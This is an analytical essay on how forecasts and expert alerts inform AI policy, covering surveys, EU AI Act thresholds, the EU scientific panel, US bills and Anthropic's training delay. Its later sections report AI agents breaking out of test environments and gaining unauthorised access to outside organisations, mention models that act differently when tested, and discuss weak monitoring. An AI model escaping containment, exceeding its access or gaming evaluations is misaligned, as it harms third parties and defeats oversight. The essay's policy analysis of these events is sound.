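Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. Anyone proposing to give a panel of experts a formal role in AI policy should first show that the panel can beat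 that algorithm.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, which it surveys every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic.

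In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern elsewhere. Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, had forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd chose which forecasts to examine and had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the sample is not neutral, though it does include some successes. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and ministers probably care more about those outcomes than about test scores.

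Todd also finds that AI company leaders were among the most accurate forecasters, and only slightly too optimistic. This complicates the design of an independent body, because people with some of the best recent records on AI's capabilities also had the most to gain from exciting investors. Their record is a good reason to hear their evidence, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

### Dates for human-level AI

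*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey was the largest of its kind, and is now most useful for showing how much a question's wording can change the answer.

The survey's combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differed by almost 70 years. Respondents to the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

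The forecasts also depended on the question format. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date for machines doing every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. A minister who saw only one of these dates would not have known how much it depended on the format.

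A similar survey in 2022 had put the date when AI could do every task at 2060, so the estimate moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

The most striking misses were in mathematics. The researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. Todd reports that another survey, of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, put the date at about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even that summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution within the year.

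| Milestone | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | Even chance by about 2045 | Reached |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Even chance by about 2050 | Reached in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof |
| Complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time | By the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May |
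| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 | Not reached |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2116 | Not reached |

The mathematics results suggest that the researchers' other dates are too late, but they don't show by how much. Proving a theorem doesn't require a robot, and a computer can often check the proof. Neither is true of wiring a house, which the researchers expected AI to manage in 17 years.

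The newer panel defines human-level AI more narrowly. A commercial system must outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert puts the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, and by 2050 at 50%.

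Having the panel vote on whether a vague milestone has been reached settles who decides, but it can confuse readers. The report accompanying the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had forecast what share of the panel would say that progress had been rapid. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will say so may think there is no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected the report after complaints from readers, who could object only because it had published the question.

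These forecasts also leave out much of what a government needs to know. Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Even if a government knew exactly when human-level AI would arrive, it would still have to guess how companies, voters and other governments would respond.

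### Probabilities of catastrophe

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI differ widely. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Grace and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

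The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if rapidly. These conditional figures are more useful to a government than a single number, because they suggest that the pace of progress affects the danger. But they do not show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk to 2%, since a world with slow progress might differ in other ways.

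A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Scoring rules are also weak where probabilities are tiny. If the true probability of an event is *b* and a forecaster says *p*, the forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by

(*p* − *b*)²

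A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.01% has exaggerated the risk a hundredfold, but the expected penalty is only about 0.0001, so they could keep an excellent record for a lifetime.

Waiting doesn't help much either. If a 20% risk is spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, the chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe is about 98%, compared with about 99.99% on the sceptics' figure. Survival until 2030 would therefore give the concerned group almost no reason to change their minds. A catastrophe would leave few or no people to score the sceptics' forecasts.

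Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory, so they regard the estimates as personal judgements that look more rigorous than they are. They also object that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which is close to Estlund's objection to rule by experts.

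*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies that probabilities can complement scenarios in policy discussions and let people track who forecasts AI progress accurately. The argument about tracking is right for forecasts of test scores but weak for forecasts of extinction, for the reasons above.

A better reply is that a government that refuses to use numbers still relies on them implicitly. Under the decision rule for the pesticide, if a government thinks a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a needless restriction and still does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a judgement about probability when they argue that restrictive policies would probably increase the risk.

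Under this rule, the concerned group would support an effective restriction if a missed danger were more than 4 times as bad as a needless restriction, while the sceptics would support it if the danger were more than about 830 times as bad. A precaution against human extinction that would do little harm if needless could easily pass both tests, in which case the disagreement would not matter. For a ban that would do great harm if needless, the decision would depend on which group's estimate the government believed, and no record of accuracy can settle which it should believe. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that these probabilities cannot justify a ban on their own, but wrong if they mean that governments can decide without making any estimate.

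### RAND's advice

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, recommends that officials use forecasts of AI to choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and then prepare for several of them. This would let officials plan without agreeing on a date or a probability, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely.

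They also want plans to name in advance the observable developments that would make officials reconsider, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Different policies should depend on different evidence. Help for workers can wait for signs of displacement in the labour market, while security measures should depend on what AI systems can do.

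This is sensible for planning, and it makes officials less dependent on a date like 2047. But planners can't prepare equally for every scenario, so they have to judge which are more likely. If they don't state that judgement, they repeat the Rumsfeld Commission's mistake of giving no probability.

The indicators also need reliable data. RAND's researchers acknowledge that AI companies hold the best evidence about the automation of AI research, and that much of what outsiders know comes from company researchers who have an incentive to emphasise that automation. A government could not use the 50% threshold until it had agreed how to measure the share and obtained the companies' records.

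Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a new investment programme would change the pace of progress. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a policy would change that chance.

### AI systems as forecasters

Governments may soon get many of these forecasts from AI. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning.

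Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports October scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems, 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100, so even the best forecasters are a long way from certainty. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

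The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same criticism more bluntly, though the company sells superforecasters' services.

Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none clearly did better after allowing for the number tested. On those questions, the test provides little evidence that either the machines or the superforecasters added any information beyond the market price.

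Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

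Before buying an AI forecasting system, a government should require a test on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against trusting claims based on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

AI systems have a weaker record on the questions that matter most for technology policy. Alexander reports that about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind RAND wants forecasters to answer. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but still trail the best human forecasters. Like people, AI systems also tend to underestimate AI. A good score on elections and share prices is therefore poor evidence that a model can forecast the effects of a new AI law.

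### Answering for a model's forecast

Bovens's account of accountability requires an actor that can explain its conduct and face consequences. A model can produce an explanation, but it cannot face consequences such as being denied reappointment or suffering damage to a career. The officials who chose the model and relied on its forecast should therefore answer for the forecast, and the company that supplied the model should answer for how it built and tested the model.

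Language models wrote most of the text of RAND's study, and the human researchers found invented citations and overconfident claims in the drafts. The researchers disclosed this, described how they had checked the text and took responsibility for any remaining errors. A forecasting body could do the same, though a probability is harder to check than a citation.

In some ways a model is easier to examine than a committee. Auditors could change one fact in the question, such as which party proposed a policy, and see whether the forecast moved. They could also have the model answer hundreds of short-term questions and score the answers within months. But that record may stop being useful when the company updates the model, and the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its forecast.

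When forecasts are quick and cheap, officials can also more easily keep asking until they get the answer they want. Congress needed a new law and many months to get a second opinion on missiles, whereas an official can rephrase a question to a model 20 times in an afternoon. If each version had a 5% chance of producing the desired answer and the versions were independent, the official would have a 64% chance of getting it at least once. An agency that uses a model should therefore record the model's version, the exact question and every answer, including those it did not use. The opposition could also use a model to make its own forecast and challenge the official one before a vote.

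Harford points out that even if the machine were accurate, experts and officials would lose the chance to learn by working through possible futures together. Tetlock and colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A minister who receives only a number may find it harder to notice when changed circumstances have made the forecast useless.

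Harford also worries that some of the world's most powerful companies will control these systems. Entries from Google DeepMind and xAI are among those that match superforecasters on the institute's test, and both companies have a large stake in AI policy. RAND's researchers argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A government would break that principle if it asked one of these companies' models whether a new AI rule would do more harm than good, even if nobody at the company had tried to influence the answer. It could ask models from several companies, but these are trained on much of the same text, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

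## Forecasts and expert alerts that trigger action on AI

Most forecasts about AI reach governments as advice, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives one legal force by placing extra duties on companies whose models are likely to be dangerous, before anyone has shown that they are. An official panel of scientists can also warn EU officials about a model, and the officials must then decide whether to act. California and New York have set their own thresholds for extra duties. Some members of Congress want a regulator that could block models, and AI companies base large decisions on their own forecasts.

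### The EU's compute threshold

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. *Article 51* puts a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

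This presumption is a forecast by legislators that models trained with that much computing power ("compute") would be among the most capable, and that the most capable models would carry the greatest risks.

A large advantage of compute over tests of what a model can do is that a company knows it in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the compute at the start. The European Commission's *Article 52* therefore requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that its model will pass it, so the duty can begin before the model exists.

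The Commission can override the presumption in either direction. A company may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether the argument is good enough. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. The company can then ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

### Whether compute still predicts capability

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

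If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that once took *C* operations to train will take, after *t* years,

*C*/*gᵗ*

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations when the EU passed the AI Act in mid-2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²³ by the end of 2026, roughly a ninetieth as many. The estimate comes from general benchmarks and may not hold for a specific dangerous capability, such as hacking.

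The EU threshold probably still covers the leading models, because their developers use far more compute than they would need to match the models of 2024. It is more likely to miss models that match the leaders a year or two later with less compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned of this early on, pointing to efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The threshold can also cover a mediocre model if its developer trains it inefficiently.

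California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It adds the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes to that of the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. The difference between the EU and the two states matters for many current models:

| Training compute | EU | California and New York |
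|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁴ | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered |
| 9 × 10²⁵, then 2 × 10²⁵ of further training | Presumed to have systemic risk | Covered |

If Kaplan counted compute as California does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the 10²⁶ operations above which California's law treats a model as a "frontier model". Anthropic is probably still covered, because a company that has trained even one frontier model must publish a safety framework if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. But the law requires a report before release only for frontier models, though Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A competitor that stayed below the threshold could lawfully publish nothing, however capable its models were.

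Outsiders would struggle to tell which models the threshold covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories complain that the EU's most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about compute. They include campaign groups that want strict enforcement, but their point applies to anyone who wants the threshold to be effective.

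A threshold like this fails much as the Bank of England's 7% unemployment threshold did, because what it measures stops tracking what matters. The Bank's committee could set its threshold aside within months. The European Commission has a similar power, since the Act requires it to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

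Lowering the compute threshold sixfold every year would soon catch universities and small firms. Regulators could rely more on capability tests, which the Act also allows, but these are less useful before training, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Compute is therefore better used to select models for close examination than to exempt models from it.

### The scientific panel

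The EU can rely on expert warnings as well as numbers. The European Commission appointed a panel of 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The experts can also warn the office about dangerous models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) protects the panel well from AI companies. Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. The Commission lists Yoshua Bengio as a member, so a warning from this panel would not be fully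 independent of the UN panel he co-chairs or the safety report he leads.

The rules give the panel less protection from the Commission. Members serve renewable two-year terms, so anyone who wants another term depends on the Commission. The Commission also appoints the chair, after a recommendation from the members, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. Members can investigate a model on their own initiative, but the rules guarantee pay only for work the AI Office has requested.

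### What an alert does

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, members may issue one if they have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk group. The procedure is as follows:

1. A majority of the panel votes for the alert. With 60 members, that takes 31 votes.
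2. The panel sends the AI Office the facts and its reasons.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until it has the answer.
4. If the AI Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
5. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

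The Commission can demand documents from the company. It can also evaluate the model, and may appoint panel members to do the work. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the evaluation to include access to the source code. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it. *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate.

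The law does not oblige the Commission to do any of this. An alert requires officials to make a decision, but they keep full control over what they decide. This division of labour is sensible because scientists can judge whether a model is dangerous but have no special authority to decide whether Europeans should lose access to it.

The procedure is weakest when the AI Office closes an alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. The office also does not have to tell the AI Board about alerts it closes. A warning from 31 scientists could therefore be dropped without any oversight body asking why. The Commission could fix this by sending the Board its reasons whenever it closes an alert and publishing them with trade secrets removed.

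The rules also don't specify how much suspicion justifies an alert. Suppose all 60 members put the chance of a serious incident at 20%. If 25 of them think 10% justifies an alert and the other 35 want at least 50%, the panel issues no alert, and officials who would have acted at 20% never learn the figure. This is the problem of inductive risk again. Jeffrey's remedy would help if members reported their probabilities to the AI Office whether or not the alert passed.

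### The first cases

The panel had only just started work when, in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office's enforcement powers had begun on 2 August.

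The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss these incidents. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. Officials asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The account mentions no qualified alert.

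An alert would have added little here, because the companies had already disclosed the incidents and the AI Office was investigating. Alerts would be most useful when the panel knows something officials do not. But the panel gets confidential company information mainly through the AI Office. A member needs the backing of a third of the panel to ask for it, and the office may refuse. So members would have to rely largely on published research and their own tests to discover a danger the office had missed.

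*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Act might not apply, because it exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers models a company is still testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the panel could warn about a model in testing, but the Commission might have no power to act until the company released it.

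The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Bills that would let a US regulator block models

In the United States, no federal regulator has comparable powers over AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would change this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

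| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. A model stays off the market if the company needs approval before release, as under the MONITOR Act, but it can be released if the regulator has to find it dangerous before blocking it. In choosing between these rules, Congress would in effect decide whether it fears blocking a safe model more than releasing a dangerous one, and an elected legislature is the right body to make that choice. Without binding standards, the regulator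 would make more of that choice, case by case.

The evidence would come from evaluations. Evaluators inside a company could see tests and incidents that the company might otherwise leave out, but they could also come to share the company's views. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow would depend much more on forecasting, since the regulator would have to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it.

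Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimates, it will be 6 to 23 times as long by then. Rules that named today's dangerous capabilities could be out of date when they take effect.

If the regulator blocked a company's model, the company could probably challenge the decision in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges can set aside federal decisions that are arbitrary or lack a proper basis. But in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast about an AI model would fit that description well. People who feared a model the regulator had approved would find it harder to sue,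 because they would have to show that the approval had harmed them personally or was about to.

The regulator would also have little protection from political pressure, since the Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026 would probably leave its chief without secure tenure. A president could press the regulator to approve one company's model and block another's. Publishing each evaluation before the decision would make such pressure harder to hide.

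### Anthropic's delay

AI companies already make decisions about their own models based on what they expect to happen. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

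Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible if Kaplan is right about algorithms, because researchers can keep improving them while the large training run is on hold.

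Nobody will be able to check the estimate, since it compares what happens with what would have happened without the delay. The estimate also covers only one possible benefit. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model even if the delay barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's staff fixed during it, and only the company can tell them.

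### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic let the outside evaluation group METR check one of its forecasts, which claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR published its review on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

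METR's review endorsed the forecast but also showed that a forecast can be right for reasons that will not last. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, METR's agreement becomes less reliable with each stronger model, and Anthropic announced new models in November. A claim of this kind should come with an expiry condition, such as a capability level above which the company has to make the case again.

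The arrangement does well on two of Bovens's three parts of accountability, information and debate. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, so METR could see far more than the auditors of the 1995 missile estimate. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. METR cannot delay a model or fine anyone, so the third part, consequences, would have to come from customers, investors or a government that read the review.

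### Who authorises, contests and corrects

| Arrangement | Who authorised it | Who can contest it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The EU's legislators | The company, with evidence about its model | The Commission |
| EU panel's alert | The EU's legislators, with members chosen by the Commission | The company, if the Commission acts | The panel can amend or withdraw it |
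| State thresholds | Elected legislatures | Companies, in court | The same legislatures |
| Federal power to block models | Congress, if a bill passes | The company, probably in court | The regulator, a court or Congress |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Nobody outside has a formal right | Anthropic |
| METR's review | Anthropic, by granting access | Anthropic, by replying in public | METR |

The public arrangements have much better authority than the private ones, but mostly companies have the right to contest them. EU law gives model developers procedural rights before the Commission acts against them, according to Springlex's copy of the Act (2024). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets firms that build products on someone else's model complain about the model's developer. A hospital attacked by an escaped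 agent could not use this channel unless it also built such products.

Rost found a similar pattern in a comparison of six ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments. Officials' ability to correct or stop a system depended largely on how well the institution was designed, while affected people's ability to challenge decisions was more consistently under strain. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The EU's rules fit it, since the Commission has strong powers of correction but the public has few ways to make it use them.

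In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that private companies can make their use of power less arbitrary by publishing rules, hearing appeals and inviting outside reviewers. But these steps don't justify their having that power, because no political community gave it to them. On this view, METR's review improves Anthropic's reasoning but doesn't give the company any right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

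Nobody needs permission to refrain from training a model, which is a good defence of the delay. It does not justify the decision to resume training in January, which the same executives will make on the same private evidence. Public law applies to that decision in one respect. If Anthropic intends to offer the model in the EU and knows that its training will pass 10²⁵ operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
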